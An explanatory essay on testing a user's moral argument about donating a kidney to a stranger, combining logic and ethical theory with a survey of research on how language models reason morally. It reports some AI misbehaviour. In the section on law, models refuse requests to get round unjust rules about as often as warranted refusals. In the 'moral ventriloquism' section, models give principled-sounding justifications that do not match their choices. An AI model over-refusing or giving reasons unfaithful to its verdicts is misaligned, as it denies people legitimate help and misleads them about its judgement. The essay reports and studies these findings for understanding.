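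The assistant can also be too charitable. If it replaced her argument with a better one about people's rights over their own bodies, it would be testing its own reasoning instead of hers. It should therefore show her the reconstruction and ask whether that is what she meant.

Dana's argument has a small gap. Her first premise is about the operation being "very risky" and her second is about "serious risk", so she needs a premise to connect them:

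1. Giving a kidney to a stranger would be very risky for Dana.
2. Anything that is very risky for Dana puts her at serious risk. (She left this unstated.)
3. Nobody has a duty to do anything for a stranger that puts them at serious risk.
4. So Dana has no duty to give a kidney to a stranger.

Writing the same argument in symbols makes its structure easier to check. Here *x* stands for anything Dana might do for a stranger, and *k* for giving a kidney. *V(x)* means that *x* is very risky for her, *S(x)* that it puts her at serious risk, and *D(x)* that she has a duty to do it. The sign ∀ means "for every", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

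1. *V(k)*
2. ∀*x* (*V(x)* → *S(x)*)
3. ∀*x* (*S(x)* → ¬*D(x)*)
4. Therefore ¬*D(k)*

To test whether the argument is valid, the assistant tries to imagine a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It can't, because line 2 connects "very risky" to "serious risk" and line 3 connects "serious risk" to "no duty". Although the unstated premise in line 2 looks trivial, checking it would reveal an equivocation. If Dana calls the operation very risky because it frightens her, while "serious risk" in line 3 refers to the chance of death or lasting illness, line 2 is false.

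If Dana had said only that people don't *usually* have to run serious risks for strangers, her premises could be true and her conclusion false, since giving a kidney might be an exception. Her argument could still give the conclusion good support, because generalisations, deductions and analogies each have their own rules, as Lara and Deckers point out. The assistant could ask her why giving a kidney is not an exception.

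Lara and Deckers suggest that the assistant could show users a logical error by formalising the argument, as above, or by matching it to a list of common fallacies. Formal notation puts many people off, and naming a fallacy can imply that the argument is definitely flawed when the assistant only suspects it is. For example, a slippery-slope argument is not a fallacy if the first step really is likely to lead to the second. Often the assistant can show the error more clearly by giving an obviously bad argument of the same form and asking the user what is wrong with it.

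### If the operation is not very risky

If the death rate of about 1 in 10,000 persuades Dana that the operation isn't very risky, she has to give up line 1 and her argument fails, though line 4 may still be true.

An assistant would commit the fallacy of denying the antecedent if it went further and said, "The operation isn't very risky, so you do have a duty." Line 3 covers only acts that carry a serious risk, so nothing follows from it about acts that don't. Singing to a stranger on the bus is safe, for example, but Dana has no duty to do it.

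To show that Dana must donate, someone would need to defend a different principle, such as "people must save a stranger's life whenever the risk to themselves is small". Dana could look for another reason to support her conclusion. She may be unable to take several weeks off work, someone may depend on her, or she may think that nobody has a claim on a part of her body. Each of these reasons would start a new argument with its own premises, which the assistant should test in the same way.

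### A child in the river

Line 3 is a general principle, so a single counterexample would refute it. The assistant could ask Dana to imagine that she is a strong swimmer, alone on a river bank, and sees the current carrying away a child she doesn't know. She puts her own chance of drowning at 1 in 1,000 if she attempts a rescue. The assistant could then ask whether she has to go in.

Dana says yes, and agrees that the risk is serious. (If she took that back, she could hardly call the operation very risky because of the danger of dying, which is about ten times smaller.) She has now accepted three statements that can't all be true:

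- Nobody has a duty to do anything for a stranger that puts them at serious risk.
- Going into the river would put Dana at serious risk.
- Dana has a duty to go into the river for a child she doesn't know.

Logic can show her that she must change at least one of her views, but not which one. If she keeps her view of the risk, she can restore consistency in three ways.

| What Dana changes | What she then believes | What happens to her argument about the kidney |
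|---|---|---|
| She gives up the principle | People must sometimes run serious risks for strangers | It loses its moral premise, so she needs another reason |
| She withdraws her judgement about the river | Going in would be supererogatory | The principle survives, and the argument depends on whether the operation is very risky |
| She narrows the principle | Nobody must run a serious risk for a stranger, except in an emergency when nobody else can help | It can survive if she adds the premise that donating is not such an emergency |

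If she withdraws her judgement about the river, the assistant can ask whether she would say the same of another strong swimmer who stood and watched the child drown. People sometimes excuse themselves in an imaginary case more readily than they excuse others.

Narrowing the principle is tempting because it lets Dana keep most of what she believes, but it is easy to abuse, since anyone can protect a principle by adding an exception for every awkward case. A good way to test an exception is to apply it to a new case that changes only the feature in question. If a patient were about to die and Dana were the only compatible donor, the narrowed principle would no longer excuse her, because this would be an emergency in which nobody else could help. If she still felt no duty to donate, something other than the emergency must have separated the original two cases for her. She might realise that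 she objects to a surgeon taking part of her body, and that her principle should have been about bodies rather than risk.

This is a small-scale search for reflective equilibrium, and what Dana adjusts will depend on which belief she would find harder to give up. An assistant can fairly insist that she change something, but it would be taking sides if it insisted she keep either the principle or her view of the river, because philosophers disagree about how much to trust judgements about particular cases.

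### One ultimate criterion or several duties

Lara and Deckers want the assistant to warn users that their judgements should not only avoid contradiction but also cohere in the light of one ultimate criterion of value. In their example, someone defends one action because it serves everybody's happiness, which this person treats as the ultimate criterion, and then demands another action out of respect for a person, whatever it does to everybody's happiness. The assistant should ask such a user for a "meta-criterion", a further standard that makes all their judgements coherent. Otherwise, Lara and Deckers think, the user's justifications would rest on reasons that can't be reconciled.

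The person in this example has contradicted themselves, because respect can't override happiness if happiness is the ultimate criterion. The contradiction comes from the word "ultimate", and the person could resolve it by saying that happiness and respect both matter and that neither always overrides the other.

W. D. Ross held a view of this kind in *The Right and the Good* (1930), where he listed several basic duties: to keep promises, repair wrongs we have done, return kindness, distribute good things justly, help others, improve ourselves and avoid injuring people. He thought none of them derives from the others or from anything deeper. A person who has promised to meet a friend but comes across accident victims has a reason to keep the promise and a reason to stop and help. Ross thought they should stop, because the duty to help is weightier in that situation. He had no formula for weighing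 duties and relied on careful judgement of each case. He answered the complaint that his list was unsystematic by saying that a theory should fit the facts of moral life before it aims at simplicity.

On Ross's view, Dana could say that her safety outweighs a stranger's need when she is deciding about her kidney, and that a stranger's need outweighs her safety at the river. An assistant that demanded a meta-criterion would tell her that her reasoning was incomplete, but it would be incomplete only by the standard of theories with a single basic principle, such as utilitarianism. The demand therefore isn't purely logical, and an assistant that made it would be less neutral between ethical theories than Lara and Deckers intend.

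Those who want a meta-criterion have a real worry. If nothing ranks the duties, people can always claim that whichever duty suits them today is the weightier one, and a meta-criterion would make this harder.

A weaker demand would deal with much of the problem. The assistant can ask Dana what difference between the river and the operating theatre makes her safety count for more in one than in the other, and then whether that difference matters in other cases. She can answer without naming an ultimate criterion. Ross's followers would have to accept the question, because they also think that two cases alike in every relevant respect should get the same verdict. If she can't name a difference, she has a reason to doubt one of her judgements. This doesn't prove that one is wrong, because people can often recognise that one thing outweighs another before they can explain why.

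### How well models judge moral arguments

Language models may not be able to do this work, even if it would be useful. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) complained in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that researchers usually grade models on their moral verdicts and ignore the reasoning. They built a test, AMAeval, that examines two steps of reasoning.

One step derives a precept for the situation from an abstract value. The other applies the precept to an action and its consequences. In an example from the test, a doctor called Lucas learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die. The value is sanctity, the precept is to uphold the sanctity of life, and the conclusion is that Lucas would violate it by helping. Applying a precept is deductive, like the steps in Dana's argument. Galatolo and colleagues call deriving a precept abductive, since the model has to find a rule that would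 explain what it means to respect the value here. Dana took a step like this when she arrived at her principle about strangers and risk.

Galatolo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to write the scenarios, precepts and arguments. For each application, they generated one argument that the action satisfied the precept and one that it did not, so that the material included plausible but wrong arguments. Human judges, all at least graduate students, rated the results. Then 18 openly available models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba rated these arguments or wrote their own.

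| Task | Lowest and highest accuracy among the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Rate a derivation on the judges' scale (five possible answers) | 27% to 42% |
| Judge whether an application is correct (two possible answers) | 49% to 71% |
| Write a good derivation | 37% to 80% |
| Write a correct application | 25% to 98% |

The second row matters most for an assistant that looks for faults. The best model judged 71% of arguments correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Models did much better at writing applications, with several scoring above 95%. Finding a flaw in someone else's argument seems to be a different skill from arguing well. Models that were good at one were generally good at the other, but Microsoft's Phi 3 14B ranked third at judging and eighth at writing.

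Writing derivations was also harder than writing applications for nearly every model, and only four of the 18 scored above 60%. Assistants like these would be more reliable at checking whether Dana's conclusion follows from her principle than at explaining what a value such as compassion requires of her.

The scores for writing are less reliable than those for judging. Galatolo and colleagues scored the writing with a small model trained on the human ratings, and in testing its judgments matched people's only 75% of the time. They also left out closed models such as GPT-4o, as well as models trained to reason at length before answering, whose reasoning they thought often resembled a stream of consciousness. The best chatbots of late 2026 are far stronger than any model they tested and would probably score much higher.

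*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) measured a narrower skill, detecting common fallacies in online comments. The model behind its tool did this with an average accuracy of 84%. The tool also generates search queries and questions about each comment, and it shows users the accuracy figure. Showing the figure is good practice for any assistant that accuses people of bad logic, because at that rate it will be wrong about one time in six.

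### Reasoning or rhetoric

A model may also give a moral explanation that sounds good but has little to do with its answer. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for this using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. At the lowest stages, people reason from punishment and self-interest; at the middle stages, from social expectations and rules; and at the highest two, from abstract principles such as universal rights.

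Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and Kohlberg's case of Heinz, who considers stealing a drug for his dying wife. They posed the dilemmas either on their own, with an instruction to reason step by step, or with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models assigned each of the more than 600 responses to one of Kohlberg's stages of moral development. These raters placed 86% of responses at the top two stages and 10% at stage four, whereas Kasat and colleagues place about 20% of people at the top two stages and about half at stage four. Model size made little difference, and the three ways of asking made no significant difference.

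Some models also gave reasons that didn't match their choices. The gaps were largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which gave high-stage justifications for choices that fitted lower-stage reasoning better. Across all the models, though, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that such talk normally reflects, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

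Much of the evidence for that is weak. Models don't grow up, so there is no obvious reason to expect their sound reasoning to be spread across Kohlberg's stages as people's is. A human philosopher might also argue from abstract principles in all six dilemmas, and we wouldn't conclude that they had missed the differences between them. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what companies train models to say, and that the models acting as judges may have given higher ratings because of the same language.

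The gap between reasons and choices is more worrying for users, because an explanation that doesn't support the answer doesn't help them assess it. But this finding also depends on assigning stages to choices, and Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not by what they decided Heinz should do.

Dana can check whether an assistant's explanation bears on her argument. If the assistant talks about dignity, compassion and autonomy, she can ask which numbered line it thinks is false, or which step doesn't follow. Even a wise-sounding explanation doesn't show a fault in her argument if it can't be tied to a particular line or step.

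### Asking instead of telling

An assistant that has found a fault can state it or ask a question that leads the user to it. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on 204 participants, who judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. One group got no help, another got an AI system's explanation of why it had classified a statement as valid or invalid, and a third got the same kind of information phrased as a question. For Dana, the explanation might be "the fact that something is safe doesn't show that you must do it", and the question might be "If something is safe, does it follow that you must do it?"

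MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that, among 210 participants, those who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than those who got explanations or no help. It also reports that the questions made people keener to check other sources.

The system in this experiment was always correct. A real assistant sometimes mistakes a sound argument for a flawed one, and its question could then lead the user to invent a flaw. The reported gain was in spotting flawed statements. People who had simply become more suspicious would also spot more of these, but they would reject some good arguments too. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page in its guidance for designers, offers the method as a way to stop people relying too much on AI. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them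 with their own users.

In Danry's later study, *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), 589 people judged news headlines with help from an AI system. Deceptive explanations persuaded them more than honest ones did, but participants found explanations less credible when the logic was invalid. Being able to spot invalid logic therefore offers some protection, though not against a valid argument with a false premise.

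Help from an AI system may not build that skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), led by Anku Rani and Danry, followed people who judged news items over four weeks. They were 21 percentage points more accurate while the AI was helping them, but when they judged new items alone just after using it, their accuracy had fallen 15.3 points by the fourth week. About a quarter thought they had improved, according to MIT Media Lab's *Your brain on AI*. Danry told the journalist Adam Conner-Simons that systems which give answers are more likely to make people reliant, while Socratic questions are better at teaching people to judge for themselves but take more time and effort.

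In *Critical Inker*, Hugenroth (2026) built both approaches into a tool for checking the logic of a text. One version marks flaws in red and explains them. In the other, a chatbot asks about a specific argument and adds a comment to the text only after the writer has put the problem into words. The second version suits Dana better if she wants to improve her reasoning, because she can't get past the flaw by clicking "accept".

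Questions are less useful to people who have already thought of them. *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes adding questions to software that predicts how well treatments for chronic back pain will work. The questions included whether the patient's age was relevant and whether the prediction had changed the doctor's initial judgement. Six spine specialists generally thought the questions would not help them reflect much, because they already considered most of these factors or thought them unimportant. But they thought the questions could be useful as reminders at the end of a tiring day, and could stop less experienced doctors from simply accepting the prediction.

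Fischer and colleagues concluded from the interviews that a good question fits the context, raises something the person doesn't routinely consider, comes at the right time, isn't too demanding, and is one the person can answer and act on. Asking Dana "Have you thought about the risk?" would fail because she has thought about little else. She might learn something from being asked "Would you feel the same if the operation were safe but took a month of your life?"

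Questions can also contain mistakes. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write the questions, a few mentioned factors, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the patients' data. A user answering a question may not check what it assumes. If an assistant asked Dana why she valued her comfort above a stranger's life, she would be right to reject the question, because the reason she had given was risk, not comfort.

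## Checking a conclusion against ethical theory and common opinion

An argument can be valid, with clear terms and accurate facts, and still lead to a conclusion that almost nobody would accept. Lara and Deckers therefore want their assistant to check a judgement's ethical plausibility by comparing it with ethical theories, common opinion and the law. The comparison can show users something they have overlooked, but it can't prove them wrong, because theories conflict and both majorities and laws have been badly mistaken.

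### What the assistant compares

The assistant can start by listing relevant considerations that the user hasn't mentioned. Dana has mentioned only the risk, not what a stranger would gain from her kidney, whether someone else might donate instead, or who depends on her. She may decide that some of these don't matter, but she should think about them first.

Next, it can explain how supporters of the main ethical theories would judge her conclusion, including where they disagree among themselves. It can also tell her how common her view is and what the law requires. No law obliges Dana to give a stranger a kidney. But many European countries require people to help a stranger in danger if they can do so without serious risk to themselves, while most American states do not.

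When an assistant tells a user that few people share their view, the user may hear an argument for reconsidering it, even if the assistant meant only to inform them. That argument is weak, so the assistant should also explain why some people hold the view.

A model may also give the law too much moral weight. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes an experiment in which his group asked models to help people get round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules. OpenAI's models refused these requests almost as often as requests where refusal was justified. Google's and Anthropic's models were better at telling the two apart.

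### Dana's conclusion under three theories

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, count everyone's wellbeing equally. If Dana donates, she faces weeks of recovery, about a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, and about a 1 in 130 risk of kidney failure that she would otherwise have avoided. A stranger would probably gain years of life and freedom from dialysis. A utilitarian comparing these would say that Dana ought to donate, and that her conclusion is therefore false. The answer could change if she had small children or could do more good in some other way. Some consequentialists ask instead which general rules would have the best results. They might reject a rule that everyone must donate, because it would cause fear and resentment.

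Duty-based ethics is more favourable to Dana. Immanuel Kant thought we have a duty to help others but considerable freedom to choose whom to help and how much. Dana couldn't ignore everyone's needs, but she could fulfil this duty without giving up a kidney. (Kant even thought it wrong to give away a tooth for transplanting into someone else's mouth, though few of his followers today would object to kidney donation.)

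Other duty-based arguments start from rights. In 1971 Judith Jarvis Thomson asked the reader to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist with kidney failure, who needs to use the reader's kidneys for nine months. She argued that staying connected would be kind, but that the violinist has no right to use them. She used the example to defend abortion, but it fits Dana's case even better.

Virtue ethicists ask how a person of good character would act, so they would want to know more about Dana. A generous person might donate, or might refuse because a disabled parent relies on them. Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and rashness, so Dana could ask whether her fear is proportionate to the danger. If she refused because she had never thought a stranger's suffering worth any trouble, a virtue ethicist would criticise her attitude, though not necessarily her decision.

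Many people would say donating is supererogatory. J. O. Urmson argued for this category in his 1958 essay "Saints and Heroes", using the example of a doctor who volunteers to work in a city struck by plague. The doctor may feel it is his duty to go, but nobody else could demand it of him or blame him for staying at home. If giving a kidney is like this, Dana is right that she has no duty to donate, and someone who does donate deserves praise.

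If donating is the best thing Dana could do, it is hard to explain why she doesn't have to do it. Defenders of supererogation reply that people have lives of their own and needn't always do what is best. A strict utilitarian can't accept this, because they think anything less than the best is wrong. So Dana and the utilitarian disagree partly about whether supererogatory acts exist.

The assistant shouldn't count the theories as votes, because the result would depend on which theories it picked. For example, Dana would lose the vote if it picked three kinds of utilitarianism but win if it picked three kinds of Kantianism.

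### If everyone with two kidneys does wrong

Suppose another user argues for the opposite conclusion, that every healthy person who keeps two kidneys does wrong. The user reasons that people must save a stranger's life whenever the risk to themselves is small, and that healthy people can do this by giving a kidney.

Zell Kravinsky, an American who gave almost all his property fortune to charity, reasoned similarly before he gave a kidney to a stranger in 2003. He put his risk of dying at 1 in 4,000, and thought refusing would mean valuing his life 4,000 times as highly as a stranger's.

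This argument leaves out several considerations. Kravinsky's ratio assumes that the stranger would die without his kidney, but dialysis keeps many patients alive for years, and another donor may come forward. "Every healthy person" is also far too many. About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and the country has many times that number of healthy adults, so not even a utilitarian would want them all to have the operation. The user might instead make a weaker claim, such as that people should volunteer for as long as anyone is waiting.

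The conclusion also conflicts with common opinion, since it implies that almost every healthy adult is doing wrong. The user can accept this or reject a premise. They could also separate wrongness from blame. Perhaps people who keep both kidneys do wrong, but blaming them for what nearly everybody does would be unfair or pointless.

### How much an implausible conclusion counts

W. D. Ross would have rejected a premise. He regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people as the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of science. Some convictions are mistaken, but we discover this by comparing them with others that hold up better. Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium also gives weight to considered judgements, those we make when we are calm, informed and have nothing to gain. The belief that people may keep both kidneys would then count against the argument, though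 a strong enough case could outweigh it.

Peter Singer gives common opinion much less weight. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), he argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He accepted that this principle would condemn the way nearly everyone in rich countries lives, but didn't think people's actual judgements affected whether his argument was valid.

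In his 2005 paper "Ethics and Intuitions", Singer tried to explain away some of those judgements. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Research by Joshua Greene had linked the judgement against pushing to activity in parts of the brain involved in emotion. Singer suggested that we evolved to recoil from violence at close range because, for most of human history, no other kind was possible. If so, our reluctance doesn't show that pushing is worse.

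But evolution presumably also shaped our concern for people who are suffering, which Singer relies on. He replies that reason alone can tell us that five deaths are worse than one. Even so, much of the appeal of his 1972 argument comes from the intuition that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in.

Critics of common opinion find their best evidence in history. In 1958 a Gallup poll found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. A year later, two thirds of Swiss voters, all of them men, refused to let women vote in national elections. An assistant could have correctly told the dissenters on either question that few people shared their values.

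These cases are less damaging to moral intuition, because what someone feels about a particular case can differ from what most people around them say. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett illustrated this in 1974 with Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck has learned that helping a slave escape is theft, and he believes he should turn in his friend Jim, but sympathy stops him. His feelings about Jim are better than his principles, which he got from common opinion.

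The assistant can help a user decide how far to trust an intuition by asking whether they still have it after learning the facts, and whether the people who share it benefit from it. For example, everyone with two healthy kidneys benefits from the view that nobody has to give one away. That is a reason to suspect the view, but it doesn't refute it, because people also benefit from the view that nobody may take their kidneys by force. Knowing whether patients waiting for a kidney agree that strangers don't owe them one would help, since they have the opposite interest.

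### Grading models on what they consider

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas, whereas most tests of models' moral abilities assess their verdicts. Some of the dilemmas are everyday problems, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. Others involve an AI system that has to act on its own.

For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for critically important to −3 for a critical flaw. Another language model then checked which of the resulting 23,018 criteria each model met. Chiu and colleagues used half the dilemmas and kept the rest private so that future models couldn't train on them. They mainly graded the reasoning that models write before answering.

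| What the criteria cover | Average share met by 14 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% to 69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% to 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% | 26.9% to 65.1% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1% | 27.0% to 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0% to 85.5% |

(In their text, Chiu and colleagues give lower averages, including 41.5% for weighing considerations and 77.5% for avoiding harm, but the scores of the individual models average out to the figures above.)

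The models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at weighing considerations. In one case about students who used AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that relying on the tutors could weaken the students' own thinking and so hurt their results in an upcoming tournament. Larger models often scored lower than smaller ones from the same company, possibly because small models write out more of their reasoning. Some companies also release only a summary of this reasoning, which might leave out points the model considered.

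In a separate test, models had to reason within a particular theory. They averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics, 64.8% on utilitarianism and 58.0% on Aristotelian virtue ethics, where individual models ranged from 27.9% to 74.7%. Dana should therefore be more careful about trusting an assistant's account of virtue ethics than its accounts of the other two theories applied to her case.

Experts did no better in a small comparison within the same project. Chiu and colleagues asked them to write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 dilemmas. The answers averaged 0.53 out of 1, and a second set defending the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55. Good philosophers evidently leave out much of what other philosophers consider important. The similar averages suggest that the criteria don't favour one side of a dilemma.

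### Models write their own lists

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* underrates models because the philosophers and models did different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good answer might contain, while the models wrote answers, which rarely mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. A language model then judged, for each of the philosophers' criteria, whether the model's list made the same point.

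| Model | Philosophers' considerations captured by its list | Score for its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know most of what philosophers would raise, but the bottom four rows cast doubt on how demanding the measure is. Llama 3.2 3B has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and can run on a phone, yet its list did almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The list scores of the large and small models overlap, whereas on the open answers the weakest of the three large models beat the best small one by almost ten points.

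Small models may know nearly as much about moral considerations as large ones, as Zhu and Lazar believe, but the grading may also have been too generous. The judge only answered yes or no to whether any item made the same underlying point, so a vague item such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" might match several specific criteria. A simple control would be to grade each list against the criteria for a different dilemma. If the lists still captured half of those criteria, much of the 81% would come from generalities.

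Zhu and Lazar also compared the texts by computer across all 500 public dilemmas, and found that 46.5% of the philosophers' points had no close match in the models' lists. That figure is probably too high, because the method can miss a match when two sentences make the same moral point in different words. The true share probably lies between this figure and the earlier one.

The considerations each side missed are more informative. In one dilemma, a music journalist has to decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher's list included the possibilities that another journalist would write the feature anyway and that the rest of the band was blameless. Only GPT-5.4's list included the unfinished investigation, the risk that the journalist's love of the band would bias him, and the option of consulting an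 editor.

Zhu and Lazar compared models' and philosophers' lists of points about 100 dilemmas, and found 2.26 times as many points unique to the models as unique to the philosophers. They had chosen dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, which put the models at a disadvantage. However, many of the models' unique points were about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions, and the philosophers had slightly more unique points about consequences than the models did.

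Zhu and Lazar then used models to rewrite 44% of the philosophers' criteria, which they considered too specific under the project's own rules. The average score for open answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. One criterion had required the answer to explain that refusing medication "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward". The new version requires only that the answer address the practical implications of refusing, which is fairer to answers that take a different approach but also easier to meet. On the rewritten criteria, all five models that Zhu and Lazar rechecked scored above 94%, including one with 4 billion parameters, so those criteria can no longer show which models reason better.

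The specific points are the useful ones for Dana. She doesn't need an assistant to tell her to consider other people, but she might not have thought about whether a relative will need a kidney one day. The experiment suggests she could get more out of a model by asking it to list twenty considerations for a good decision about donating, and then to mark those missing from her own argument. An essay on the same question would probably leave out more considerations.

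### Reasonable answers for relevant reasons

Even a complete list of considerations does not show that a model can use them well. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test models' moral abilities, and 52 of them compared the models' judgements with some standard answer. Reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, so there may be no correct answer to compare with. Only 10 papers assessed whether the model's judgement was reasonable.

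Snoswell and colleagues think we should expect from models what we expect from each other. A reasonable adviser reaches conclusions within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. By this standard, an assistant could reasonably tell Dana that she has no duty or that she probably does, but not that the stranger's life doesn't matter. Somebody still has to decide which range is acceptable, and the Swiss voters of 1959 would have chosen the wrong one.

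The survey also points to two gaps in the tests. Only three papers examined whether models notice that they need more information, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave were the real basis for its judgement.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about that second gap. It distinguishes moral performance, producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A model that had memorised good answers to familiar dilemmas would perform well on them but could fail on a new one.

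They propose testing models on unfamiliar cases and changing one detail at a time. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not when you are planning a surprise party, so a model's answer should change with that detail but not with the day of the week. Joshua May, one of the researchers, told the university magazine UAB Reporter (2026) that he doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, though future ones might.

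Dana can try a simple version herself by telling the assistant that she has a three-year-old, then asking again in a new chat with the name of her street instead. If mentioning the street changes the assistant's judgement as much as mentioning the child does, she has good reason to ignore that judgement.

### Distractions and framing

Irrelevant details have changed models' judgements in several experiments. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added unrelated emotional text to moral scenarios. In one set, negative text raised the probability that models would call an act wrong by up to 44%, and most of the positive texts lowered it, by up to 25%.

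In another set, taken from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, Shaw and colleagues also measured how much the models appealed to values such as care, fairness and loyalty. These measures typically changed by less than 2%, even though the verdicts shifted. A reader of one of the explanations could not have told that a stray piece of text had affected the verdict.

Wording can also affect a model's moral judgements. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios and found that models' ratings then matched people's less closely, though some models were affected more than others. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when it was described as existing, but only about 34% of the time when the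 same trade-off was described as new. Their advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias toward the status quo. For Dana, keeping both kidneys is the status quo, so a chatbot with this bias might favour her conclusion for a bad reason.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compared models with people who had no training in ethics. *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Lab's review of this research, reports that the models generally did better on standard scenarios, but that several did significantly worse than the people when the researchers hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

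Newer models seem to have overcome this weakness, at least in written scenarios. Lazar, whose group did both studies, describes a larger one in which models read 1,000 cases with and without distractions, including some from earlier research. The models picked out much the same morally relevant facts either way. He acknowledges that the test may be too easy, although the distractions badly confused one very small model.

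These results may be compatible with those of Shaw and colleagues, who found that verdicts changed while the values the models mentioned stayed much the same. A model can list the right considerations and still give a verdict influenced by something irrelevant. This is another reason for Dana to use an assistant's list but treat its verdict with caution.

### Choosing between two patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Penn State and presented at a conference in 2026, compared how models and people chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The people's answers came from earlier experiments. The patients differed in age, drinking habits, health, number of dependents and other traits.

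When every trait favored the same patient, models and people agreed. When the traits favored different patients, people tended to weigh them against each other, but models often chose based on a single trait. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Most people preferred a patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred one with fewer.

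The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 comparisons, people went against the majority choice 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that the models are overconfident, because the researchers questioned many different people but put the same questions to each model repeatedly. One person asked the same question repeatedly might also give the same answer every time.

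A second experiment is more convincing. When Dickerson and colleagues let respondents flip a coin instead of choosing, people often did, but models rarely did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference. Fetzer (2026) describes this as "unwarranted confidence" in *Who gets the kidney?*, an article for Penn State. Hosseini told her that people may flip a coin because they don't want to be responsible for the choice, so a coin flip isn't always a sign of doubt.

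Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. The models began to choose the coin flip, which made them look more uncertain, but they didn't learn when to choose it. More than 60% of their flips came in cases where people had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where people had flipped.

All the models in the study are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may behave differently. Still, an assistant that tells Dana how people judge a case like hers should say how much those people disagree, not just which view is more common.

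### Whose common opinion

An assistant that says "most people" would agree with Dana should be able to say which people. A model learns about common opinion from its training text and from the people who rated its answers, and neither source represents the world's population. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites research on Delphi, a model trained on moral judgements, which found that its principles were close to liberal Western views, for example in putting autonomy ahead of community and religious purity.

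Language and place of training also affect how a model handles moral questions. MINT Lab describes one study in which models trained mainly on English expressed more individualistic moral beliefs, while models trained on Chinese gave more priority to family and social harmony. In another, GPT-4 reasoned roughly as well in Spanish, Russian and Chinese as in English, but an older ChatGPT did no better than chance in Hindi. If Dana's family sees a decision about her body as partly theirs, an assistant that treats it as hers alone is following one tradition among several.

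The tests have a similar slant. More than four fifths of the experts who wrote the criteria for *MoReBench* came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and nearly three quarters were men. The participants in the kidney experiments were mainly from Western, educated populations, and Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all the theories behind the tests they surveyed were Western. A high score may therefore show only that a model reasons like a particular group of people. Haas and colleagues suggest that researchers may need a global effort to develop tests for different cultures.

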